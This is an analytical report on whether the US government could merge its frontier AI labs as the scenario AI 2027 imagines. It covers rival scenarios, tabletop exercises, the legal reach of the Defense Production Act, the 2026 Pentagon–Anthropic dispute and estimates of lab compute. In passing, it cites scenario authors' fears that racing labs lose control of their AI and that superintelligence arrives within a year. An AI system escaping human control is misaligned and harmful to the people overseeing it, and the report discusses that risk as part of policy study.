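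The team's more recent proposals would also move compute away from research. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading labs spend around half of their compute on AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to about 10%. A lab with a fixed number of chips would then have about a fifth as much compute for research as before.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that slowing down American labs would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have fewer strong American models to imitate and fewer algorithms to steal. If this is right, the objection that China would catch up is weaker, because a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than it would against a fully independent rival. The leader would also have less need of a merger to protect that lead. The effect would be small against a rival that already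 has what it needs, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027* after the theft of Agent-2.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A missed an obvious political possibility, that the government would take over the AI companies. People dislike these companies and their chief executives, the reader argued, so politicians competing to sound tough would find a takeover the easiest thing to promise. The reader also doubted that Washington could make a deal with China while private companies still owned the technology. Plan B partly answers this complaint by giving the president control of the labs, but the motive there is rivalry with China. A government that took over the labs to satisfy angry voters might instead want to shut down their research, and would then have no reason to pool their chips.

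*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay published soon after the scenario, objected to the surveillance that Plan A might allow, among other things. One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D. On this view, abuse would be harder under Plan A because more companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see far more of how developers trained it and governments regulated it. The comparison is persuasive, and it counts heavily against a merger, which leaves the fewest developers, but it doesn't show that the inspections in Plan A would be acceptable in themselves.

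In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader worried that published research would eventually help somebody build superintelligence on modest hardware, where no inspector would find it, and wanted to restrict what researchers could tell one another. One of the scenario's authors answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Secrecy would be much easier in a merged project with cleared staff and guarded offices, but outsiders would have little way of knowing whether its models were safe.

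### Played exercises

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop game in which players, unlike characters in a written scenario, can refuse to go along with the plot. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 sessions of it. Around ten players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of the leading lab and the AI systems. The game starts shortly before AI automates its own research. Players announce their moves in turns, and a facilitator decides what happens next.

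*Intelligence Rising*, a game by Shahar Avin and other researchers, gives teams control of the American and Chinese governments and of large technology companies. The teams choose policies and invest in research over several rounds. In a 2024 paper that drew on the experience of facilitators of 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues found that races were destabilizing, that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain, and that cybersecurity was very important.

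In the *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American research organization, participants act as senior national security officials who meet to advise the president during an AI crisis. They don't run competing labs over several years, so the exercises are better suited to learning what advice officials would give than to studying how a merger would unfold.

None of these exercises appears to have a published count of how often the players in charge of governments centralized AI development. Such a count would be useful, but it would not give the probability of a merger. If the president merged the labs in 15 of 25 games, that would show that the move came naturally to people who had read the same briefing and started from the same crisis, but not that the real chance is 60%. The players chose to attend a game about AI, many may already know *AI 2027*, and none faces a court or an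 election.

Games could show more about the bargain that the American merger in *AI 2027* depends on. If different people played the five company leaders, the organizers could see how many held out and what they demanded. But a player loses nothing by giving up an imaginary company, so a game would probably make agreement look easier than it is.

Games are even less informative about the speed of research, because the organizers have to set it. If they assume that twice the compute makes research 1.5 times as fast, every merger that doubles a lab's compute will have that effect, however many times people play. It is just as hard to test how much a merger disrupts research, because a player can combine five labs in one sentence and the next turn usually begins with the new project already at work.

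### Scenarios that keep the labs apart

In Plan D of *AI 2040*, the American labs stay separate and race one another. In Hamamoto's timeline, AI can automate coding in early 2030 and makes software research 5 times as fast as it is today. That multiplier reaches 25 by mid-2030, then passes 250 and reaches 2,000 by the end of the year. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, with a multiplier of 10,000. The sequence takes about a year, as it does in *AI 2027*.

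All five authors who gave odds considered Plan D the most likely path, with estimates from 25% to 50%. They call it "atrocious". They expect most such races to end with the labs losing control of their AI, and they fear dictatorship or a world war even if the labs keep control. Plan D's main problem is that research moves too fast, so a merger that only sped it up would make that problem worse. A merger would help only if the merged project used its extra speed to gain time for a pause, or if ending the competition between the labs allowed them to slow down.

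*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), more explicitly separates the speed of AI progress from the concentration of development. Its five scenarios, each with two possible endings, differ on whether automated research produces rapid progress or AI development levels off, and on whether one actor dominates or several compete. Progress can therefore be rapid with several competing developers, or gradual with one dominant developer. One company might also become dominant without a merger, by outgrowing the rest.

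CFG also says that models whose weights anyone can download encourage innovation and prevent power from gathering in a few hands, though they require strong defenses against misuse. A state that merged its labs would instead have fewer developers to watch but would give the remaining one far more power.

CFG and *AI 2027* agree that automated research could bring very rapid progress, but their agreement is not fully independent evidence. While writing its scenarios, CFG got informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team and held structured sessions with outside experts. The two groups still made different choices about concentration, which suggests that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't by itself lead to believing in a merger.

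### The scenarios compared

The speeds in the table are for each scenario as a whole, since no scenario isolates the effect of merging. For the plans without a merger, the fourth column gives the position when the plan begins.

| Scenario | Who merges | By what power | How far AI has automated research by then | Stated effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, United States | OpenBrain and five trailing companies | Defense Production Act, after a bargain with their leaders | Almost completely | OpenBrain regains its lead; no figure for the merger alone |
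| *AI 2027*, China | Chinese companies, around DeepCent | A decision by the national leadership | Very little when the merger begins | DeepCent still advances at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027 |
| Situational Awareness | Leading American labs, perhaps with allied ones | Contracts or a joint venture; no law named | Partly, with AI starting to automate software engineering | None given for the merger |
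| Hastings-Woodhouse | American AGI developers | Possibly the Defense Production Act | Not specified | None given |
| *AI 2040*, Plan B | Major American labs | Presidential control; legal basis not given | Not yet fully | Takeoff lasts two to three years |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Nobody | A US–China agreement, with licensing and inspections | Not yet fully | Takeoff lasts about six years |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | Nobody | None needed | Not yet fully | Takeoff lasts about one year |

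## Whether emergency powers can move compute from one company to another

Kokotajlo and colleagues are the only scenario writers who name a specific law for their merger, the Defense Production Act (DPA). The DPA gives a president strong powers over new orders and new supplies, weaker powers over data centers that other companies already run, and almost none over the people who work there. A president could therefore start a merger by order, but would need substantial cooperation to finish one within a month.

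### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the original law had seven titles, and Congress let four expire in 1953, including Title II, which allowed the government to requisition property (take it for public use). Titles I, III and VII remain.

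Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) divides this authority in two. The first part lets the government put its own order ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do regularly, including for software and IT services. The second lets it require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate for national defense. The government used these broader powers during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and Trump and Biden used them during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents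 have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have had little occasion to decide how far it goes.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026) in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the president can control the civilian supply of a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

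Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, but it would not go far toward buying out a frontier developer. Purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, and the fund behind them may carry no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year. A single large AI data center costs billions of dollars. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, but the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

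Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including one to gather information. President Biden used that power in an order, since rescinded, requiring AI companies to report on their training and model weights. Title VII also lets competing companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and protects them from antitrust law when they do.

In June 2026 Trump invoked this provision for makers of munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes the responsible Pentagon official, who wanted to bring companies together to discuss supply chain problems. The move only allowed the companies to start working together, but Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that it took nine months to prepare, nine times as long as the whole American merger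 in *AI 2027*.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. Most of its powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, including the Title I power to give orders priority. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, thought that this power, of those that lapsed, would have the widest effect on contractors. Congress revived the Act in November and in December extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

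The Act did not lapse on that date either, because in early September 2026 Trump signed a short-term funding law that also extended the government's defense production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). An August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended the powers to December 11, 2026, without changing them. In October the administration announced that it would use DPA money to increase fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). When Congress returned from its Thanksgiving recess, it still had no agreement on government funding after December 11. Another stopgap seemed inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and it could extend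 the DPA again.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, to September 30, 2031. Its bill would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit would do little to prevent a merger during an AI race, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. If Congress passed neither this bill nor a similar one, the law behind the November 2027 merger would depend on a series of short extensions.

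The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that the sunset doesn't cover. They include the section on voluntary agreements and another that protects companies from damages when obeying a DPA order makes them break a contract. If the rest of the Act lapsed during a crisis, companies could still agree to work together, but the president would lose the power to make them do so.

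### Priority orders and new chips

The easiest demand to defend would be for priority on a cluster that a cloud company rents out. In the story, OpenBrain has a high-priority defense contract, and contractors can pass such a priority on to their suppliers. The cloud company would therefore have to serve OpenBrain before its other customers, whether or not it consented.

The cloud company's best objection would come from the Commerce Department's regulations. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may refuse a priority order if it doesn't supply what was ordered or if the buyer won't meet its usual terms. That would not help a company that rents out clusters every day, but it might well help a rival lab whose data center runs only its own models, since the lab could argue that it doesn't rent out computing power.

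Allocating all new AI chips to one developer goes further, but the statute still supports it fairly well. Chips are scarce materials, and the president could point to the rationing of metals in the 1950s. The companies that lost their deliveries would reply that rationing divided a scarce metal among many users, while this order would give every new chip to their competitor. They would also cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress granted a vast power in vague language. The Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Neither the chipmaker nor the companies that lost deliveries would have to consent, but any of them could sue.

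Redirecting new chips to one company is slow. Suppose that the world has 100 units of compute, of which OpenBrain has 20 and all American companies together have 70, and that the stock of chips doubles everywhere in a year. If every new American chip goes to OpenBrain, it will have 90 of the 200 units at the end of the year, or 45%. That is close to the 50% it reaches in *AI 2027*, and nobody has to give up an existing data center. But after one month it will have only about 23%. A government that began a year before it needed the compute could use its better-established powers to get OpenBrain most of the share it has in *AI 2027*. But in the slowdown ending, the president starts when DeepCent is only weeks from catching up.

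### Existing data centers

To get the chips in a month, the president must reassign capacity that rivals are already using. The best argument that the president can do this rests on the word "facilities" in the allocation power. Government lawyers could argue that the owner keeps its property and only has to serve a different user, under conditions the president may set. They could add that the president can order a rival to accept a contract to sell computing power to OpenBrain. James Baker notes that some federal agencies already think they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies don't normally supply, though he believes Congress would have to authorize this clearly.

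The rival would answer that this is in effect a seizure, and would cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's most famous decision on presidential seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the steel companies sued. Fifty-five days after the seizure, with the war still going on, the Court ruled against him six to three. It held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

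When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) still allowed the government to requisition property, but his lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis and did not use it. Congress let Title II expire the next year, so a president today doesn't have that option.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A rival lab would say that Congress showed its will when it let the requisition power lapse but kept the allocation power. The government could reply that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it, and that Congress left the word "facilities" in the law. But if OpenBrain used the whole data center with no end date, the owner would keep little more than legal title, and a judge might struggle to distinguish this from requisition.

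Other statutes offer limited help. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over plants whose owners refuse certain military orders, but that provision concerns goods for the armed forces' own use. A private company's AI experiments would be hard to describe that way.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Owners normally claim the money after the taking, so compensation would make a merger expensive without necessarily delaying it. A company losing its chips could argue that giving them to a competitor isn't a public use, but the Supreme Court has read that phrase broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it let a city take homes for private redevelopment. The company would have a stronger argument that Congress never authorized the taking.

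Emergency powers, as written, would let the president reassign existing data centers without their owners' consent. But an unwilling owner would have a good chance of persuading a judge to block the order, at least for a few weeks.

### Closing a rival and taking its models and staff

An order to shut down a rival's AI project has the weakest basis in the Defense Production Act. Title I lets a president allocate scarce supplies and require companies to perform contracts, but it contains no general power to forbid a company from doing research. The government's best argument would be that it can allocate all of a lab's computing capacity to national defense, leaving the lab nothing to run its project on. The lab could still rent chips abroad, publish research or wait for the order to expire. Closing the lab for good would require its consent or a new law.

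Model weights present a different problem, because a lab can hand over a copy in hours and keep the original. The Act defines services to include developing a "critical technology item", and the government could argue that this covers transferring a trained model. But most leading labs sell access to their best models and keep the weights secret, so they would object that the government was demanding a product they had never offered. They would also want compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. A court might still enforce the order, but it would demand much more of a lab than putting one customer's order ahead of others.

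The DPA does not allow the government to assign researchers to a new employer. Its closest provision covers a pool of industry executives whom the government can call on for national defense, and they join voluntarily. Researchers can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude means they cannot be forced to keep working. Their chief executive cannot consent to a move on their behalf. The merged project would have to persuade each researcher it wanted, perhaps by offering much better pay or arguing that their country needed them.

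### The deal in *AI 2027*

The negotiated sale in *AI 2027* avoids most of these difficulties, but it depends on the chief executives' cooperation, as Kokotajlo and colleagues rightly say. The president's threat is useful even though his power is uncertain, because either side could lose in court. James Baker likewise says of the DPA in general that its availability can be enough to get a result without an order.

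The Defense Production Act would still be useful if both companies agreed to the deal. A purchase of this size would normally have to wait at least 30 days for antitrust review, and a government-supervised voluntary agreement might protect some of the companies' cooperation from antitrust liability in the meantime. But the voluntary agreements provision is meant for cooperation between separate companies, and it might not cover the permanent sale of one company's data centers to another. A formal order would also protect companies from liability to customers who suddenly lost service.

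A chief executive's agreement might not be enough. Directors owe duties to shareholders, and many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where selling nearly all of a company's assets requires a shareholder vote. A lab whose main assets were its chips and models would probably need a vote to hand them over. Investors who received a token payment for data centers worth billions would have good reason to sue, even if their chief executive had been promised a seat. The directors could reply that the president had left them no choice, but a court would then have to decide whether his order was lawful, which the deal was supposed to avoid. Banks that had lent against the data centers might raise the same question.

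Congress could remove most of these doubts with a new law, and it has done something similar before. In August 1916 it authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used this power in December 1917 to run the country's competing railroads as one system. The companies kept their property and got their lines back in 1920, and a March 1918 law based their compensation on recent earnings. This is a better precedent for pooling compute than the Manhattan Project, because the government combined assets that rival companies already owned. It also shows the value of preparation, since Congress had granted the power sixteen months before Wilson needed it. Officials in *AI 2027* draw up their plan only three months ahead and never ask for a new law.

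### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The closest real test of this kind of bargaining came in February 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract that barred using its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit any lawful use. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company did not agree by that Friday.

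Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026) gives the deadline as 5:01 p.m. on February 27. Amodei still refused to allow Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that such uses would be unlawful, but the two sides could not settle.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same model without the restrictions in the contract, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that it offered no one an unrestricted Claude. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer he cites, thought neither argument was certain to win. Rozenshtein suggests that the allocation power is broad enough to favor the government somewhat in this version of the dispute.

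He considers it much harder to justify an order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, since a retrained model looks like a new product. His closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel. But forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training choices as expression.

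Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, were more critical of the threat. They said it was likely the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history, because the government was trying to redesign a private product's safety features. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the DPA in this way would be unprecedented.

Few lawyers seem to have argued the opposite case in detail. When The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* shared Rozenshtein's analysis, it asked readers to suggest credible contrary views. The closest came the previous September, when Stewart Baker (not James Baker, who reads the Act narrowly) urged Trump to use the DPA to protect AI companies from copyright claims in *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). His proposal assumes that the DPA can reach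 well beyond priority orders, but it would have helped AI companies, so it offers little guidance on whether a president could take their property.

The government did not carry out its threat. Instead, on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, with six months to phase out its products. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation political theater and predicted that it would not last. Because the government cut Anthropic off instead of compelling it under the DPA, no judge had to decide whether the original demand was lawful.

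This outcome makes the easy bargain in *AI 2027* less plausible. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for far less than a merger would require, since the company would have kept its chips, staff and models. Anthropic still refused, despite the threat and the likely loss of government business. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But the merger in *AI 2027* needs all five trailing companies to agree at once.

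The comparison is limited because Anthropic objected on principle to particular uses of its model, while a company that was losing the race might care more about money and a place in the winning project. In the story, DeepCent is also about to catch up, whereas in February 2026 Anthropic faced a contract dispute. A more frightening emergency might make companies more willing to cooperate and judges less willing to interfere.

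If a company did fight a formal order, Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest, because the DPA carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A restraining order issued before the chips changed hands could stop the merger during the month when OpenBrain most needed the chips. If it came later, OpenBrain might already have run weeks of experiments that a court could not undo.

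### Whether Washington would pick a winner

Even with a sound legal basis, the president would have to take computing power from five American companies and give it to a sixth, OpenBrain. The obvious political objection is that the government would not favor one company over the others. The other five would have investors, employees and customers across the country, and their data centers would bring jobs and tax revenue to places represented in Congress. The Pentagon would also depend on a single supplier, with no alternative if OpenBrain failed or raised its prices.

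In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's clear lead makes it the obvious choice to receive the other companies' compute, and the leaders of those companies get seats on its oversight committee. The real labs were much closer together in late 2025, so picking one of them would be more contentious.

Aschenbrenner's joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government might make the choice less visible, but somebody would still have to decide whose model to build on and whose researchers to put in charge.

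The Anthropic dispute also shows that an administration is willing to treat American AI companies very differently and to punish one of them in public. That makes favoritism among the labs easier to imagine. But the government excluded one supplier and kept several, which was much easier than closing five companies for the benefit of one would be.

Congress could also penalize a president for using the DPA this way. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the DPA against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it. Their warning carries some weight because Congress has to renew the Act so often. Democrats then did well in the November 2026 elections and were set to take over the House in 2027. They could demand limits on Title I in return for renewing the Act, or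 let the Act lapse.

Presidents of both parties have nevertheless found new uses for the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* describes how Congress has widened the definition of national defense over the years. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that a wartime law has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. A merger of AI labs would continue that trend, but it would also take compute from some companies in the favored industry and give it to another. Companies fight harder against losing property than against missing out on a subsidy.

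Government shareholdings might encourage or hinder a merger. If Washington held 10% of each of six labs, about the size of its stake in Intel, closing five of them for token payments would wipe out most of the value of five public investments, which would be awkward to explain to voters. The government could avoid this by exchanging its shares in those labs for shares in the merged company, and private investors might accept the same exchange. OpenBrain's owners would have to give up part of their company, but the other labs' shareholders would have a better reason not to sue than a seat for their chief executive gives them.

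Full nationalization would avoid the complaint that the state was enriching one company's owners. Its supporters can argue that elected officials should control a technology that may become as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and that a public owner has less reason to rush a product to market. But the government would have to buy out the company that would otherwise have gained compute as well as those that would have lost it, and it might drive away the researchers whose work it wanted. Nationalization would also make a presidential power grab easier.

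The merger in *AI 2027* seems less likely than closer regulation, government contracts or government shareholdings, all of which can start small and leave every company in business. A frightening discovery about China's progress could change this quickly. The president would then have to explain why giving the chips to one company was better than giving every company defense contracts, and the answer would depend on how useful it was to combine the compute.

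### The powers of the Chinese state

China's leaders would face fewer legal obstacles. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian facilities and materials, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilization. They would probably not need to use this law. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, the government controls permits and much of the lending, and state bodies hold small stakes with board seats in some technology firms, including ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

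A Chinese company could not realistically expect a court to block the leadership's decision the way an American court blocked Truman's. It could still cooperate slowly, keep its best engineers on its own products or understate how many chips it had. Some chips are smuggled, which gives their owners a reason not to declare them. The central government could quickly order the companies to work with DeepCent, but finding out whether they were complying would take longer.

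## How much compute a merger would bring together

A government with clear authority over chips still needs access to enough of them to make a merger worthwhile. In AI 2027, the American merger multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5. OpenAI, the most obvious real counterpart, had a smaller share of the world's chips at the end of 2025 than OpenBrain has in the story. Merging the five largest American labs around it would have multiplied its compute by about 3.4. But some of those chips would have been hard to use quickly, and OpenAI was growing so fast that it could expect to reach the same total on its own within a year.

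### How AI 2027 reaches its figures

Chips vary widely in computing power, so forecasters convert them into H100 equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that leading developers relied on most in 2024. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia's later B200 performs 2.5 times as many, so a million B200s count as 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The unit works best for training. A chip's speed at running a finished model depends more on how fast it can read its memory, so two pools with the same number of H100 equivalents may differ in how many AI researchers they can run.

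Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the story, that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He calculated the growth rate, about 2.25 times a year, by multiplying the yearly increases he expected in chip efficiency (1.35 times) and chip production (1.65 times). He thought fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to that memory, would limit production most. He left out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

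The leading developer's compute grows faster than the world's because its share also rises. Dean used OpenAI as his example of the leader. He put its share of world compute at 5% at the end of 2024 and 20% three years later, as growing revenue lets it crowd out other users. He put the growth of the share at about 1.5 times a year. With world compute growing 2.25 times a year, the leader's compute grows by 2.25 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times a year.

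The 20% figure is for the end of 2027, but the story already gives OpenBrain that share in August. Dean estimates the leader's share at 18% for August to December 2027, and a jump from 18% to 50% would multiply its share by 2.8. The notes to the story by Kokotajlo and Lifland contain a larger error. They give the project 100 million H100 equivalents in September 2027, which is Dean's total for the whole world at the end of that year. He estimates that the leader has 12 million in that quarter.

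### What the labs really have

The most useful public check on these shares is *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half. The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis because the company disclosed how much power its data centers could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for the labs inside Google and Meta are based on a guess that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips.

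| Developer | H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's lab | about 2.4 million together | Mostly TPUs at Google; Nvidia and some AMD at Meta |
| All five | about 5.8 million | Mixed |
| Whole world, in operation | about 16 million | Mixed |

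The world total assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use. If they take six months, only about 12 million H100 equivalents were running, and every lab's share was larger. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, close to the 18 million that Dean had forecast.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more compute than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* extends the estimates for the five labs, using power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of large data centers.

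The leading company could quite plausibly have 20% of the world's compute in late 2027. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If it kept that pace while the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI's share would rise from about 11% to 20% by mid-2027. If the world's compute tripled each year, as it did in 2025, OpenAI wouldn't reach 20% until early 2028. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster, so two companies may end up with 20% each.

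### Three sizes of merger

Merging only the five real labs would have increased the compute under OpenAI's control from 1.7 million to 5.8 million H100 equivalents. That is a 3.4-fold increase, compared with 2.5-fold for OpenBrain in the story, because OpenAI started with a smaller share of the pooled compute. The merged developer would still have had only about 36% of the world's compute, or perhaps 45% at the top of Epoch AI's ranges. If the government had chosen Anthropic instead, Anthropic's compute would have increased almost sixfold with the same chips in the pool.

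A government could also take cloud capacity that other customers use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's compute in late 2025. Giving OpenAI all of it would have been a five- to sevenfold gain. But those chips also run social media recommendations, image generators, biology models and the AI services of thousands of smaller companies. If the merged developer could use five sevenths of them, the proportion that AI 2027 assumes for American compute as a whole, it would have had about half of the world total. To reach the 50% in AI 2027 at the end of 2025, the government would therefore have had to take chips from ordinary cloud customers as well as merge the labs.

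The possible gain from a merger shrinks as the leader's share of compute grows. OpenBrain already has 20% of world compute, so a merger in a country with 70% could multiply its compute by at most 3.5. A leader with 35% could at most double its compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of world compute between them and grew a third faster than the world each year, they would use about 80% within five years. A merger at that point would mostly join two companies, and if they were equal in size, the merged project would have about twice the compute of either one.

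How much the United States needs a merger depends partly on China's share of world compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts that share at about 11.5% measured by electric power, but only about 5% in H100 equivalents, because China's chips do less work per watt. If DeepCent had 5% instead of the story's 10%, OpenBrain would have four times DeepCent's compute before any merger and ten times afterwards. The 5% figure covers chips that China owns, but Dean also includes chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore that he thinks Chinese companies use, which brings his figure for China's share in late 2024 to 14%.

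### What the gain is worth in months

A developer that keeps buying chips gets more every month, so the one-time gain from a merger can be measured by how long that growth would take to match it. If the leader's compute multiplies by *r* each year, it reaches *g* times its present size after *t* years, where *rᵗ* = *g*, so *t* = ln *g* / ln *r*. With *g* = 2.5 and *r* = 3.4, *t* is 0.916 / 1.224, or 0.75 years. The merger in the story therefore adds as much compute as OpenBrain would gain in nine months of ordinary growth.

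The table gives the same calculation for other gains and growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain of 2.5 (AI 2027) | Gain of 3.4 (five labs) | Gain of 6 (with cloud capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (OpenAI through 2025) | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 3.4 times (Dean's leader) | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 2.25 times (Dean's world total) | 14 months | 18 months | 27 months |
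| 1.6 times (possible rate around 2031) | 23 months | 31 months | 46 months |

Whether a nine-month wait matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. In AI 2027, OpenBrain needs more chips within weeks. Ordinary growth adds only about 11% to its compute in a month, and it could not buy enough chips in that time to reach 2.5 times its current compute. In a takeoff lasting three years, growth at the same rate would multiply its compute by 39. A developer could then match the merger's extra chips by waiting nine months, a quarter of the takeoff, so the government would have much less reason to close five companies to get them.

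A merger would still be useful in a longer takeoff. If OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute after the merger and both then grow at the same rate, it still has five times as much three years later. But OpenBrain would have gained part of that advantage anyway. With its share growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would go from 20% to 50% without a merger in about two and a quarter years, if the other labs kept losing share. The merger makes that increase happen sooner, and afterwards the share has little room left to rise.

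Slower growth in compute would make a merger more valuable. Europe 2031 projects that the power drawn by AI data centers will grow only 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the finest circuits on chips are scarce. On the trend that Dean uses, chips also do about 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, so compute would grow about 1.6 times a year. A 2.5-fold gain from merging would then equal almost two years of growth. The case for pooling chips is therefore stronger for a takeoff in the early 2030s, because labs would need longer to reach the same total by buying more chips.

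### Compute that would be slow or impossible to use

Closing a lab doesn't necessarily free its chips, because the lab may not own them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Dean expects the leading developer to own only about 6% of world compute at the end of 2027 while using 20%. A merger order would have to bind the cloud companies as well as the labs, or transfer the leases. That may be fairly easy, since xAI has already agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Rented chips are also easy to count twice, once under the company that owns them and again under the one that uses them.

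Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips the labs don't control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this compute belongs to the lab. Counting it would raise both labs' totals by roughly a quarter. The gain from merging the five labs would then fall from 3.4 to about 3, because the leader's compute would grow by a larger proportion than the pool's.

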